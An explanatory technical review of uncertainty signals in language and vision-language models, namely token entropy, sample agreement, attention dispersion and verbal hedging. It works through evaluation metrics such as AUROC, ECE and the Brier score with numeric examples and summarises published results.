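# Token entropy, sample agreement, attention dispersion and hedging as uncertainty signals in language and vision-language models

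## What are the four signals and how is each judged?

Uncertainty estimation gives each of a language model's answers a number that should be high when the answer is likely to be wrong. This is needed because language models write equally fluent text whether or not it is true. *Revisiting Uncertainty Estimation and Calibration of Large Language Models* (Tao, Dong and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a New York lawyer who used ChatGPT for legal research and then filed case citations that the model had made up. With a usable score, a system could hold back its doubtful answers. It could also hand them to a human operator, as *Benchmarking Uncertainty Quantification Methods for Large Language Models with LM-Polygraph* (Vashurin, Fadeeva and colleagues) suggests.

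Researchers have tried to estimate a model's uncertainty from four signals: the probabilities of the words in its answer, the agreement between repeated answers, the spread of its attention over the input, and the hedging in its text. A December 2025 paper by Sanogo and Ardiccioni combines all four into one score. The same signals apply to vision-language models, which take images as well as text.

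### From a photograph to an answer

Suppose someone gives a vision-language model a photograph of a dog on a beach and asks, "What breed is the dog?" The dog is a harrier, an English hound that looks like a large beagle.

The model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. Software cuts the photograph into a grid of patches, and an image encoder turns the patches into vectors called visual tokens. These join the text tokens in one sequence. A 24 by 24 grid, for instance, can yield 576 visual tokens.

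The model then writes its answer one token at a time. At each step it computes a number, called a logit, for every entry in the vocabulary, and a function called softmax turns the logits into probabilities that sum to one:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

Here $z_i$ is the logit of token $i$ and $T$ is the sampling temperature. Suppose only three continuations of "The dog is a" have any real chance, "beagle", "harrier" and "foxhound", each a single token, with logits of 2, 1 and 0. At a temperature of 1 their probabilities are 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. Halving the temperature raises the probability of "beagle" to 0.87, while doubling it lowers that probability to 0.51 and makes the other two more likely. At a temperature of zero the model always takes the most probable token, so repeated runs should give the same answer.

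Before producing each token, the model also combines information from earlier tokens, including visual ones. Attention weights set how much each earlier token contributes. A model has many layers, each with many attention heads, and the weights within each head are non-negative and sum to one. When the model produces "beagle", one head might put nearly all its weight on the patches that show the dog, while another might spread its weight over sand, sea and sky.

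### The four signals and the access they need

Token entropy measures how evenly the next-token probabilities are spread over the vocabulary. It is zero when one token has all the probability and rises as other tokens gain probability. Sample consistency measures how much several answers to the same question agree in meaning when drawn at a temperature above zero. Attention dispersion applies the entropy formula to attention weights, so it is low when they concentrate on a few image patches and high when they scatter. Verbal hedging is doubt expressed in the wording of an answer, as in "this appears to be a beagle, possibly a harrier".

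Comparisons often include two related signals. One is stated numerical confidence, where the user asks the model for a number between 0 and 100. The other is P(true), where the user shows the model its own answer, asks whether it is true or false, and takes the probability the model assigns to "true".

Vashurin and colleagues divide uncertainty methods by the access they require. White-box methods need the logits, the internal layer outputs or the model itself, while black-box methods need only the generated text. A finer division helps for the four signals because some interfaces return token probabilities but nothing else from inside the model.

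| Signal | Access | Extra work |
|---|---|---|
| Token entropy | Probabilities of the chosen token and its alternatives | Almost none |
| Sample consistency | Text alone | Several full answers per question, then a comparison of their meanings |
| Attention dispersion | The model's weights, so that the user can run it and record its attention | Storing and averaging attention over heads and layers |
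| Verbal hedging | Text alone | A word list, or a second model as judge |

Access to token probabilities has narrowed at the main providers. Interfaces return them as logprobs, their natural logarithms, so 0.67 becomes about −0.4. OpenAI still lists a request option for logprobs, but its *Using GPT-6* requires developers to remove both the logprob and temperature settings unless reasoning effort is set to "none". GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol don't have that option. GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna do, so they can still return logprobs for answers given without prior reasoning. OpenAI's *Using GPT-5.4* has the same rule for the earlier GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, while the original GPT-5 models return an error for logprobs at any setting.

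Even where an API returns logprobs, calculating entropy requires the probabilities of the alternative tokens as well as the chosen one. A list of the top few tokens gives only an approximation. In the OpenAI forum thread *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, one user reported that GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 returned the chosen token's logprob, but requests for two or more alternatives failed with a server error. Another user later got twenty alternatives from GPT-5.4 but still got the error on GPT-5.4-mini.

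Google introduced logprobs for Gemini on its Vertex AI platform in July 2025. Dong (2025), in *Unlock Gemini’s reasoning*, presented them as a way to see the scores of the chosen token and its top alternatives. In *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models (3.1 Pro, 3.6 Flash)*, J_Kvt asked on Google's developer forum whether their absence was a bug and was told that Gemini 3 models intentionally no longer return them. Gemini's servers also now ignore any temperature a developer sets, according to Google's *Gemini 3.6 Flash* and *Developer's guide to Gemini 3.7 Flash*. A researcher studying sample consistency who sets a temperature of 0.7 may therefore get no error message and run a different experiment from the one intended.

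Anthropic's compatibility layer, which accepts requests written for OpenAI's software, ignores requests for logprobs and leaves that field of the response empty, according to Anthropic's *OpenAI SDK compatibility*. The layer allows only one answer per request, so ten samples take ten requests. It also returns an error for temperatures below 1 on Claude 4.7 and later models. Anthropic says its own interface returns an error for any non-default temperature on Claude Opus 5. That model reasons before it answers by default, but the interface leaves out the reasoning text, including any hedging, unless the developer asks for a summary.

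Someone using GPT-6 Astra through OpenAI's interface can look for hedging and compare repeated answers, though only at the temperature the provider has fixed. They cannot measure token entropy there, and measuring attention dispersion requires having the model's weights. Tao and colleagues left internal-state methods out of their comparison of 80 models because real deployments do not supply the activations.

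### Doubt about a question and doubt about an answer

In the dog example, the model gives "beagle" a probability of 0.67 and "foxhound" 0.09. Each probability belongs to a particular answer, but the entropy of the distribution at that step is the same whichever breed the model names. Tao and colleagues separate uncertainty about the response the model gave from uncertainty about the question. Methods based on several samples measure uncertainty about the question. *A Survey on Uncertainty Quantification of Large Language Models* (Shorinwa, Mei and colleagues, 2024) reports that some researchers reserve "confidence" for a particular answer and "uncertainty" for the question, while many others treat the words as near opposites on one scale.

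For a particular answer, the natural starting point is its probability, the product of the probabilities of its tokens:

$$P(y \mid x) = \prod_{l=1}^{L} P(y_l \mid y_{<l}, x)$$

where $x$ is the input, $y$ the answer and $L$ its length in tokens. An answer of three tokens with probabilities 0.9, 0.8 and 0.6 has a probability of 0.43. Every further token can only lower the product, which makes long answers look doubtful merely for being long. Tao and colleagues therefore take the geometric mean, here 0.76, and use one minus that figure, 0.24, as the uncertainty.

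A question-level score may not reflect how well the samples support the answer a system displays. Suppose ten samples give "beagle" six times, "harrier" three times and "foxhound" once, and the system displays "foxhound". Comparing all the samples with one another would give a moderate score, though only one sample gave the displayed answer. Comparing each sample with the displayed answer gives a score for that answer.

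Doubt also has different causes. Statisticians call it epistemic when it comes from missing knowledge and aleatoric when it comes from randomness or ambiguity that no further training would remove. Shorinwa and colleagues give the seventh decimal digit of the square root of 2 as an example of epistemic doubt (GPT-4o mini answered 6 instead of 5) and tomorrow's temperature as an example of aleatoric doubt. *Systematic Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation Methods in Large Language Models* (Hobelsberger, Winner and colleagues, 2025) classifies unclear phrasing in yes/no questions as an aleatoric source and gaps in knowledge as an epistemic one.

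If the photograph contained a second dog, the question "What breed is the dog?" would be ambiguous. The model might then split its probability between "beagle" and "poodle" even though it could name either dog's breed correctly, and the entropy could be the same as for a single dog whose breed it cannot recognise. An uncertainty score alone therefore does not show whether to ask the user which dog they mean or to consult a reference book or an expert about the breed.

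### Why uncertain is not the same as wrong

The four signals measure how the model's probabilities are spread, how much its answers vary, where its attention falls and which words it uses. None of them measures whether the answer matches the dog's actual breed, so a model can appear confident on all four and still be wrong. If most harriers in the training data were labelled "beagle", a model shown a harrier could give "beagle" a probability of 0.99, repeat it in every sample, attend closely to the dog and use no hedge. A model may also hesitate between two breeds and pick the right one.

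Confident errors are easy to find. Shorinwa and colleagues asked GPT-4o mini for the best cookbook by Jamie Feldman, who is probably an invented person, and it named a book that does not seem to exist. When they asked how confident it was, it apologised and offered another book, by a different author. Hobelsberger and colleagues point out that repeated sampling fails when the model gives the same wrong answer each time. They also tested Llama 3.2 3B, a small open model, on GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems. Its stated confidence averaged 98.8 per cent, but it got 65 per cent of the problems right.

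The link between a signal and error is statistical, so researchers have to measure it on questions whose answers they already know.

### Measuring how good a signal is

Researchers mostly judge these signals with four measures, which six invented answers can illustrate. In this example, the model names the breed in six photographs, and some method gives each answer a confidence between 0 and 1. Uncertainty is one minus confidence. The table lists the answers from most to least confident.

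| Answer | Confidence | Correct? | Errors if the system answers down to this row |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.95 | Yes | 0 of 1 |
| B | 0.90 | Yes | 0 of 2 |
| C | 0.85 | No | 1 of 3 (33%) |
| D | 0.80 | Yes | 1 of 4 (25%) |
| E | 0.70 | No | 2 of 5 (40%) |
| F | 0.60 | No | 3 of 6 (50%) |

AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the probability that a randomly chosen wrong answer has a higher uncertainty than a randomly chosen right one. Chance gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. Three right answers and three wrong ones make nine pairs. A and B each have less uncertainty than all three wrong answers, which gives six correctly ordered pairs. D has less than E and F but more than C, which adds two. The AUROC is 8/9, or 0.89. (A tie would count as half a pair.)

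Coverage at a risk limit is the largest share of questions that the system can answer while keeping its error rate on them below a set limit. The system answers from the top of the table and stops at some row. With a limit of 30 per cent, it can stop at D, where it has made one error in four answers and its coverage is 4/6, or 67 per cent. Stopping at C would break the limit, so one has to check every row rather than halt at the first breach. With a limit of 20 per cent, the system can answer only A and B, and coverage falls to 33 per cent. The single confident error at C halves the coverage at this limit, but it puts only one of the nine pairs used for AUROC in the wrong order.

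Coverage is the more practical measure, but it depends on both the quality of the signal and the accuracy of the model. A model that errs on 3 per cent of questions has full coverage at a 5 per cent error limit even if its uncertainty scores are random. AUROC depends only on how the signal ranks right answers against wrong ones, so it is well suited to comparing signals on the same answers.

Neither measure takes any notice of what the confidence values are, only of their order. Calibration is about the values. Among answers with a confidence of 0.8, about 80 per cent should be right. The usual summary is expected calibration error, or ECE, which sorts $n$ answers into $M$ bins by confidence and averages the gap between accuracy and mean confidence, weighting each bin by its size:

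$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\bigl|\mathrm{acc}(B_m) - \mathrm{conf}(B_m)\bigr|$$

With two equal bins, below 0.5 and from 0.5 up, all six answers fall in the upper bin. Their mean confidence is 0.80 and their accuracy is 0.50, so the ECE is 0.30. With ten bins, the number used by both Tao et al. and Hobelsberger et al., the same answers give an ECE of 0.35. Any reported ECE depends partly on the choice of bins, and this effect is larger when there are fewer answers.

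The Brier score avoids bins. It is the mean squared difference between each confidence $c_i$ and the outcome $o_i$, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one:

$$\mathrm{Brier} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(c_i - o_i)^2$$

A lower score is better. The six answers score 0.27, and most of that comes from C, E and F. A method that gave every answer a confidence of 0.5 would score slightly better, at 0.25, but its AUROC would be 0.5, making it useless for deciding which answers to hold back. Its ECE on these six answers would be zero, since half of them are right.

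So a score can rank answers well and still be badly calibrated, though here the calibration is easy to fix. Replacing the six confidences, in order, with 0.9, 0.8, 0.6, 0.4, 0.2 and 0.1 preserves their ranking, so AUROC stays at 0.89 and coverage is unchanged at both limits. The Brier score falls to 0.14 and the two-bin ECE to 0.10. Ten-bin ECE falls only from 0.35 to 0.30, because each bin now holds at most one answer and its accuracy can only be 0 or 1. With so few answers, the new values are fitted to the outcomes, so a real correction would have to be fitted on separate questions.

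Measured results show the same split between ranking and calibration. Hobelsberger and colleagues compared the probability of the answer with CoCoA, a score that multiplies the answer's negative log-probability by its disagreement with other samples. On TriviaQA, a set of factual questions, both had an AUROC of 0.841, but the ECE was 0.147 for answer probability and 0.167 for CoCoA. On GSM8K, answer probability ranked better, with an AUROC of 0.838 against 0.786, but CoCoA was better calibrated, with an ECE of 0.081 against 0.104. Tao and colleagues also found across their 80 models that good calibration does not guarantee good ranking.

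These calibration figures depend on how the log-probabilities were rescaled. Because log-probabilities don't lie between 0 and 1, Hobelsberger and colleagues cut off extreme values and stretched the rest to fit that range. Stretching them differently would have changed the ECE but not the AUROC. Entropy, attention dispersion and counts of hedging words are not probabilities of being right either. AUROC and coverage can be computed from them directly, but ECE and the Brier score require converting them into confidences first. Vashurin and colleagues do this with a held-out set of questions. They sort its answers into bins by uncertainty and use the average quality in each bin as the confidence. This conversion can also change the ranking, since a bin of more uncertain answers may by chance have a higher average quality.

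## What does token entropy measure, and when does it mislead?

Token entropy costs almost nothing, because a model computes the probabilities behind it at every step anyway. At position $t$ of an answer it is

$$H_t = -\sum_{v \in V} p(v \mid y_{<t}, x)\,\log p(v \mid y_{<t}, x)$$

where $V$ is the vocabulary, $x$ is the input (the question and any image) and $y_{<t}$ are the tokens already written. Natural logarithms give a result in nats and base-2 logarithms give bits. One nat is about 1.44 bits.

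In the dog example, where the three breeds had probabilities of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09, the entropy is 0.83 nats. Three equally likely breeds would give 1.10 nats, the maximum for three tokens.

The other common score is the negative log-probability of the chosen token, $-\log p(y_t \mid y_{<t}, x)$. It is 0.41 if the model writes "beagle" and 2.41 if it writes "foxhound", while the entropy is 0.83 either way. Entropy is the average negative log-probability over all possible tokens, weighted by each token's probability at a temperature of 1. The two scores can differ even when the model picks the most probable token. Suppose that token has a probability of 0.5, so its negative log-probability is 0.69. If one other token has the remaining probability, the entropy is also 0.69. If a hundred other tokens share it equally, the entropy is 3.00.

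Token entropy measures how spread out a model's predictions for the next token are, which can differ greatly from how random the event being described is. Toney-Wails and Wails (2025), in *Certain but not Probable?*, asked GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek-Chat to flip a coin. A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit. Both models answered "heads" all ten times, with a mean entropy of at most 0.02 bits, even when the prompt said that the coin was fair. Asked to roll a die, both always answered "4", and GPT-4.1's entropy was 0.28 bits, compared with 2.58 bits for a real die. (The models' entropies are slight underestimates because the interfaces returned only the twenty most probable tokens.) These answers were valid, but their entropy did not show that the outcomes were random.

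### From one token to a whole answer

An answer has many tokens, so someone has to decide how to turn their entropies into one number. The usual choices are the mean and the maximum:

$$H_{\text{mean}} = \frac{1}{L}\sum_{t=1}^{L} H_t \qquad\qquad H_{\text{max}} = \max_t H_t$$

Some researchers use the plain sum, or a weighted mean in which some tokens count for more. They also have to choose which tokens to include. They can use only the answer span, which is the part that states the answer (here, the breed), or the full response, including any reasoning. Some work on visual reasoning uses the full response.

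Suppose the model writes "The dog is a beagle." and its six tokens, counting the full stop, have entropies of 0.05, 0.02, 0.01, 0.10, 0.83 and 0.05. It then adds 18 tokens of polite filler, each with an entropy of 0.02.

| Aggregate | Short answer | Same answer with filler |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.18 | 0.06 |
| Sum | 1.06 | 1.42 |
| Maximum | 0.83 | 0.83 |
| Answer span only | 0.83 | 0.83 |

The model's uncertainty about the breed is the same in both columns, yet mean token entropy falls by two thirds and the sum rises by a third. The maximum and the entropy of the answer span don't change. However, a single irrelevant token can set the maximum, and measuring the answer span requires locating it, which is easy for a one-word answer like "beagle" but hard for a page of prose.

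The best uncertainty score varies by dataset. *Unconditional Truthfulness* (Vazhentsev, Fadeeva and colleagues, 2025) compares scores by their prediction rejection ratio, which measures how much the quality of the remaining answers improves as a system discards the most uncertain ones, up to half of them. The ratio is 0 for discarding at random and 1 for discarding in the ideal order. With the open model Llama 3.1 8B, mean token entropy scored 0.42 on SamSum, a dataset of conversation summaries, while the probability of the whole answer scored 0.11. On CNN news summaries the order reversed, with 0.06 for mean entropy and 0.33 for answer probability.

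### Reading entropy at a low temperature

All these figures depend on the softmax temperature. With logits of 2, 1 and 0, the entropy is 0.83 nats at a temperature of 1, 0.44 at 0.5 and about 0.0005 at 0.1. Dividing the logits by 0.1 widens the gap between the top two from 1 to 10, which raises the probability of "beagle" to 0.99995 even though the model has no new information about the dog.

A low temperature can lower AUROC because it changes the order of the entropies as well as shrinking them, and AUROC depends on that order. For example, suppose two tokens have logits of 2 and 1.9 at one step, while at another step one token has a logit of 2 and nine others have a logit of 1. At a temperature of 1, the entropies are 0.69 and 2.23, so the second step looks more uncertain. At 0.1, they are 0.58 and 0.004, so the first does. Entropy at a low temperature detects little more than near ties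 for first place and loses most of the information about the other candidates.

Anyone with access to the logits can avoid this problem by computing entropy from them at a temperature of 1, whatever temperature the model uses to write its answer. Software that returns scores after applying the decoding temperature can distort the entropy. A comparison of twelve models measured the size of this effect.

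### Several right answers

Even at a temperature of 1, high entropy can reflect a choice of wording rather than doubt about the facts. An answer identifying a dog as a beagle could start with "The", "This" or "It", and the entropy at that step includes the uncertainty over which word comes first.

Questions with several correct answers have the same effect. Ma, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating LLM Uncertainty with Logits*, asked Llama 2 to name a president. The first token of the name had a probability of only 0.377, because the model had learned the names of many presidents. Its answer to a question about the future of the universe had a very high probability, because it had learned only one hypothesis. Judged by probability, the answer about the universe would be the more reliable one, even though that physics question is unsolved.

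Training produces this pattern because the usual objective, cross-entropy, rewards a model for matching the frequencies in its data. If two correct answers are equally common, the model does best by giving each a probability of 0.5, for an entropy of 0.69 nats. Learning one correct answer lowers the probability of the other.

Ma and colleagues argue that softmax discards the information needed to tell "I know several answers" from "I don't know". They imagine a model that has met a question three times in training, with three different answers, and another that has met it 3,000 times with the same three answers. The probabilities could be identical. Their method, LogTokU, therefore goes back to the raw logits and treats the $K$ largest as amounts of evidence $\alpha_k$. Its measure of missing knowledge is

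$$\mathrm{EU} = \frac{K}{\sum_{k=1}^{K}(\alpha_k + 1)}$$

Logits of 20 and 18 give the same probabilities as logits of 30 and 28 (0.88 and 0.12), so the entropy is the same, but EU is 0.050 for the first pair and 0.033 for the second. LogTokU multiplies EU by an entropy-like term for the spread among the candidates, so a token counts as unreliable only when both are high. It then averages this product over the least reliable tokens in the answer.

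On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, LogTokU had a higher AUROC than entropy on all six Llama models tested. The gain ranged from 0.024 on the 3-billion-parameter Llama 3 (0.710 against 0.686) to 0.075 on the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 (0.718 against 0.643).

The theory behind it is weaker than the results. Adding 10 to every logit leaves the cross-entropy loss unchanged, so nothing in the loss requires a well-trained model to have larger logits. Ma and colleagues reply that the loss can be rewritten to contain a term that restrains the logits' scale, but rewriting the loss can't change its value. If the level of the logits does carry information, that information must come from how training changes the model's shared weights, and the case for it is empirical.

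### Filler in long answers

The table above shows how filler dilutes the mean. In *Language Model Uncertainty Quantification with Attention Chain*, Li, Qiang and colleagues (2025) measured the effect on nine open models that reason in text before answering. On GSM8K, the mean entropy of the full response had an AUROC of 0.618 and the sum 0.671. On MATH, a harder set of math problems, the figures were 0.693 and 0.786.

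The sum did better in these two sets partly because wrong answers tended to be longer, and a sum grows with length. Its advantage shrank where right and wrong answers were closer in length. *VLM-UQBench* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) found that answer length can be a strong signal in vision-language models too. With Gemma 4 12B, length alone separated photographs with quality problems from clean ones with an AUROC of 0.87, largely because the model refused to answer 71 per cent of the questions about the poor photographs.

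Token-SAR is a more principled repair, which gives more weight to tokens that matter to the meaning. It deletes each token from the answer in turn, uses a second model to measure how much the meaning changes, and weights the token's negative log-probability by that change. Deleting "beagle" changes the meaning a lot and deleting "the" hardly at all. But the method has done badly in comparisons with plain token entropy. Hoche, Brellmann and Franchi (2026), in *Leveraging Visual Signals for Robust Token-Level Uncertainty in Vision-Language Generation*, tested it on seven vision-language models and four sets of questions about images. Averaged over the models, its AUROC was lower than token entropy's on every set, including 0.588 against 0.650 on VizWiz, a set of photographs and questions from blind people. In text-only models, Vazhentsev and colleagues tested the full SAR method, which also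 draws several samples. Its mean rejection ratio over eleven tasks was 0.258, against 0.313 for mean token entropy, though SAR did better on short factual questions.

Li and colleagues instead find the important tokens by tracing attention back from the final answer. Their method selects the earlier tokens that received the most attention, then repeats this from those tokens until it reaches the question. It estimates confidence from the answer and at most ten of the selected tokens. Its AUROC was about the same as that of mean entropy on GSM8K and MATH, and clearly higher on BBH, a mixed set of reasoning tasks (0.667 against 0.594). Calibration improved more, with ECE on MATH falling from 0.353 to 0.258.

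### An early mistake that makes the rest look certain

A language model treats everything it has written so far as given. Vazhentsev and colleagues asked Llama 3.1 8B for the most widely spoken language that is not an official language of the United States. Its answer began with "Spanish", which had a low probability, but all the tokens after it had high probabilities because they only completed a sentence about Spanish. The uncertainty of the whole answer was 0.06.

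The missing quantity is the probability that a later statement is true whether or not the earlier one was. If $T_i$ means that statement $i$ is true, then in the simplest case

$$P(T_2) = P(T_2 \mid T_1)\,P(T_1) + P(T_2 \mid \text{not } T_1)\,\bigl(1 - P(T_1)\bigr)$$

Suppose the first statement has a 0.4 chance of being true, and the second has a 0.95 chance if the first is true and a 0.1 chance if it is false. The second statement's overall chance of being true is then 0.95 × 0.4 + 0.1 × 0.6, or 0.44. The model's token probabilities resemble the 0.95, and the 0.1 cannot be calculated from them.

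Vazhentsev and colleagues therefore learn the dependence from examples. They grade a model's answers to questions with known answers, then fit a linear regression that predicts the grade from each token's probability, its attention to up to ten preceding tokens and the confidence already estimated for those tokens. Low confidence in an early token can thus carry over to later ones, and the score for the Spanish answer rises to 0.75. On Llama 3.1 8B, the method's mean rejection ratio was 0.545, against 0.313 for mean token entropy, and it added only 5 per cent to the running time. Most of the improvement came from the attention weights.

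This is the largest gain of any repair here, but it depends on having graded examples that resemble the test data. When the researchers left one question-answering dataset out of the training and tested on it, the mean ratio over five such tests was 0.434, barely above the 0.419 that answer probability achieves without training. When they trained on questions and tested on summaries and translations, the method did much worse than answer probability.

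### Falsehoods the model has learned well

Weighting tokens does not help if every token has low entropy, as when a model has learned to label harriers as beagles. Entropy depends only on how the model spreads probability across the candidate tokens, and here "beagle" gets nearly all of it.

In *Semantic Energy*, Ma, Pan and colleagues (2025) examined questions for which all the sampled answers had the same meaning. In some datasets, nearly half of these unanimous answers were wrong. Semantic entropy, the entropy of the samples after grouping them by meaning, is zero for all such questions, so it cannot distinguish the right answers from the wrong ones (its AUROC among them is 0.5).

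Their fix again uses raw logits. It averages the logits of the chosen tokens over each answer and over the samples with the same meaning, then reverses the sign so that large logits mean low uncertainty. The AUROC on the unanimous questions rose to between 0.589 and 0.667, depending on the model and dataset. Over all questions, it rose by between 0.028 and 0.059.

Some well-learned errors therefore seem to be weakly detectable in the logits. However, Ma and colleagues compared their score only with semantic entropy, which cannot distinguish between questions whose sampled answers all agree. They did not test ordinary token probabilities, which also differ between such questions and might have produced part of the same gain without any theory of evidence.

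### Answers that owe nothing to the image

Vision-language models have a special form of this problem. Hoche and colleagues point out that a model shown a picture of a blue orange and asked for its colour may confidently answer "orange". The text it learned from made that answer likely before it processed the image.

Park, Oh and colleagues (2026), in *VAUQ*, measured the effect with ViLP, a dataset that pairs the same question with an ordinary picture and with one that contradicts common knowledge. On the ordinary pictures, token entropy had an AUROC of 0.83 with LLaVA-1.5-7B and 0.68 with Qwen2.5-VL-7B. On the contradictory ones, it fell to 0.48 and 0.45, both slightly worse than guessing (0.5).

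Their method checks whether the answer depends on the image. After the model has answered, it adds up the attention from the answer's tokens to each image patch, hides the patches with the most, and computes the entropy of the same answer again. The score is

$$s = H(y \mid \text{image}) - \alpha\,\bigl[H(y \mid \text{masked image}) - H(y \mid \text{image})\bigr]$$

with $\alpha$ usually between 0.5 and 1.5. Suppose two answers both have an entropy of 0.10. Hiding the patches raises the first to 0.90 and the second only to 0.12. With $\alpha$ at 1 the scores are −0.70 and 0.08, and the second answer, which the model would have given almost regardless of the picture, counts as the more doubtful.

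This raised LLaVA's AUROC from 0.48 to 0.70 on the contradictory pictures and left it at about 0.84 on the ordinary ones. The term in brackets alone did better on the contradictory pictures (0.75) but much worse on the ordinary ones (0.61), so the combination is a compromise. Choosing the right patches to hide makes only a modest difference. On VisualCoT, where annotators marked the region of each picture that contains the evidence, the AUROC was 0.752 with the whole image blanked out, 0.778 with the most attended patches hidden and 0.786 with the marked region hidden.

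Wang and colleagues independently tested the method on Qwen2.5-VL-7B and found a much smaller benefit. They measured how well it distinguished clean examples from unclear photographs, unclear questions and mismatches between the two. Its AUROC was 0.80, 0.82 and 0.76 respectively, against 0.78, 0.81 and 0.74 for entropy without masking. These differences are within the margin of error. Their test uses ambiguous inputs, whereas ViLP uses images that conflict with the model's expectations. The two results are consistent if the method helps mainly when the image conflicts with a strong expectation, which is also when plain entropy performs worst.

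Hoche and colleagues use the image differently, to decide how much each token counts. For each token, they compute the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the next-token distributions with and without the image; this divergence is zero when the two distributions are identical. They also compute the token's visual attention mass, the share of its attention that goes to the image. They rescale each quantity to sum to one over the answer, then use it to weight the token entropies.

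| Average AUROC over seven models | OKVQA | VizWiz | VQA-RAD | AdVQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain token entropy | 0.627 | 0.650 | 0.642 | 0.612 |
| Weighted by change in distribution | 0.628 | 0.664 | 0.638 | 0.605 |
| Weighted by visual attention mass | 0.648 | 0.676 | 0.670 | 0.629 |
| Weighted by both | 0.653 | 0.679 | 0.684 | 0.631 |

The change in distribution alone clearly improved on plain entropy only on VizWiz. It made almost no difference on OKVQA and did slightly worse on the other two datasets. The combined version improved on plain entropy by two to four points, and most of that gain came from attention. It kept a smaller advantage on every model with one setting per model instead of one tuned for each dataset.

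The weights reduce the noise from irrelevant tokens, but they don't help detect a confident error such as calling the blue orange "orange". If the answer is a single token, its weight is fixed, so the ranking of answers is the same as with plain entropy. In a longer answer, a confident "orange" has an entropy near zero, and weighting it can't make it large.

### Entropy over long reasoning

Many current models write long reasoning traces before they answer, and most tokens in these traces have almost no entropy. *Mitigating Overthinking in Large Reasoning Language Models via Reasoning Path Deviation Monitoring* (2026) examines 45.9 million tokens from three text-only models distilled from DeepSeek-R1. The 60 per cent of tokens with the lowest entropy contributed almost nothing to the total entropy. The largest contributions came mainly from transition words, which link one reasoning step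 to the next. *Adaptive Entropy-Sparing for Efficient Reasoning* (2026) also reports high entropy at such words.

Mean entropy over a trace therefore depends heavily on how often the model changes direction, which may reflect a hard problem or just a discursive style. *PEAR* (2025) links higher mean entropy to longer and more exploratory traces, so the mean varies with length here as well, even though dividing by length should have removed that effect.

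How entropy changes along a trace may be more useful than its average. In *ERR+* (2026), the running mean of token entropy fell more sharply in traces that ended in a correct answer than in those that did not. But these curves are averages over many traces, so the difference may not be enough to tell whether an individual answer is correct.

*Entropy trajectory shape predicts LLM reasoning reliability* (2026) measures entropy over final answers rather than tokens. After each reasoning step, the researchers had the model finish the problem five times and computed the entropy of the five answers. For example, entropy might go 1.33, 0.95, 0.50, 0 in one trace and 1.33, 0.50, 1.05, 0 in another. The total drop is the same, but only the first trace falls at every step. The odds of a correct answer were 2.5 times as high for traces with steadily falling entropy, whereas the size of the total drop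 had practically no correlation with correctness (−0.06). This method measures sample consistency throughout the reasoning and requires five completions per step.

Token probabilities from the final answer alone can be overconfident, because the reasoning trace has usually reached a conclusion by then and the answer only copies it. Li and colleagues balanced their test sets so that half of the answers were wrong. On GSM8K, the mean probability of the answer tokens had an ECE of 0.494, about what would result if nearly every answer had a probability near 1. The probabilities still ranked correct answers above wrong ones better than chance, with an AUROC of 0.609 on GSM8K and 0.742 on MATH. On MATH, they did better than the mean entropy of the full response.

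Researchers disagree about what the entropy of a reasoning trace means. *Demystifying Entropy-based Selection for Chain-of-Thought Compression in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) reviews work that treats high-entropy tokens as the forks where the real reasoning happens, and other work that finds entropy within the trace uninformative and favors using the first token of the answer. It is also unclear whether a high-entropy token marks a real fork or only uncertainty.

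### What post-training does to entropy

Developers first train a model to predict text and then adjust it, often by reinforcement learning, which rewards good answers. This post-training changes what the model's probabilities mean. Suppose the evidence available to the model gives a probability of 0.6 that a dog is a beagle and 0.4 that it is a harrier. The best policy for predicting text is to give the two words those same probabilities, for an entropy of 0.67 nats. If each correct answer instead earns a reward of 1, the best policy is to say "beagle" every time. The entropy then falls to zero, even though the answer is wrong 40 per cent of the time.

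Developers usually limit how far a model may drift from its earlier probabilities, so the collapse is rarely complete. The coin that always came up heads is consistent with this collapse, although Toney-Wails and Wails did not test the same models before post-training. Tao and colleagues found in their comparison of 80 models that post-training affects the quality of uncertainty estimates.

A fall in entropy is a good sign only if the probability moves to the right answer. *The Stepwise Informativeness Assumption* (2026) tests whether the true answer gains probability as the entropy of the answer falls, using sixteen models, including base models, instruction-tuned models and models trained by reinforcement learning. An entropy threshold set on one version of a model will therefore probably need to be reset after further training, since an entropy of 0.1 nats may then correspond to a different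 error rate.

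## What does agreement between sampled answers reveal?

When sampled repeatedly on the same question, a model tends to repeat a fact it has learned but give a different answer each time if it is inventing one. Sample consistency uses this difference to measure uncertainty. It needs only the text of the answers and compares their meanings, so a difference in wording, as between "It's a beagle" and "The dog is a beagle", should not count as uncertainty.

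### From ten answers to one number

The procedure is to sample several answers to the same question at a temperature above zero, compare them by meaning, and turn the comparisons into a score. Hoche, Guimard and Franchi (2026) point out in *Semantic Uncertainty Quantification Needs Factual Equivalence* that researchers have worked mostly on the scoring and compare answers with tools borrowed from other tasks.

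Take the ten samples from the dog example, where six say "beagle", three say "harrier" and one says "foxhound". The simplest score measures how far the samples depart from one particular answer, usually the first one, which the user sees. Fadeeva, Goloburda and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Throw Away Your Beams*, write it as

$$U_D(y^*) = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M}\bigl(1 - s(y^{(i)}, y^*)\bigr)$$

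where $y^*$ is the first answer, $y^{(1)}$ to $y^{(M)}$ are the samples and $s$ is a similarity between 0 and 1. If $s$ is 1 for the same breed and 0 for different breeds, the score is 0.4 when the first answer was "beagle" and 0.9 when it was "foxhound".

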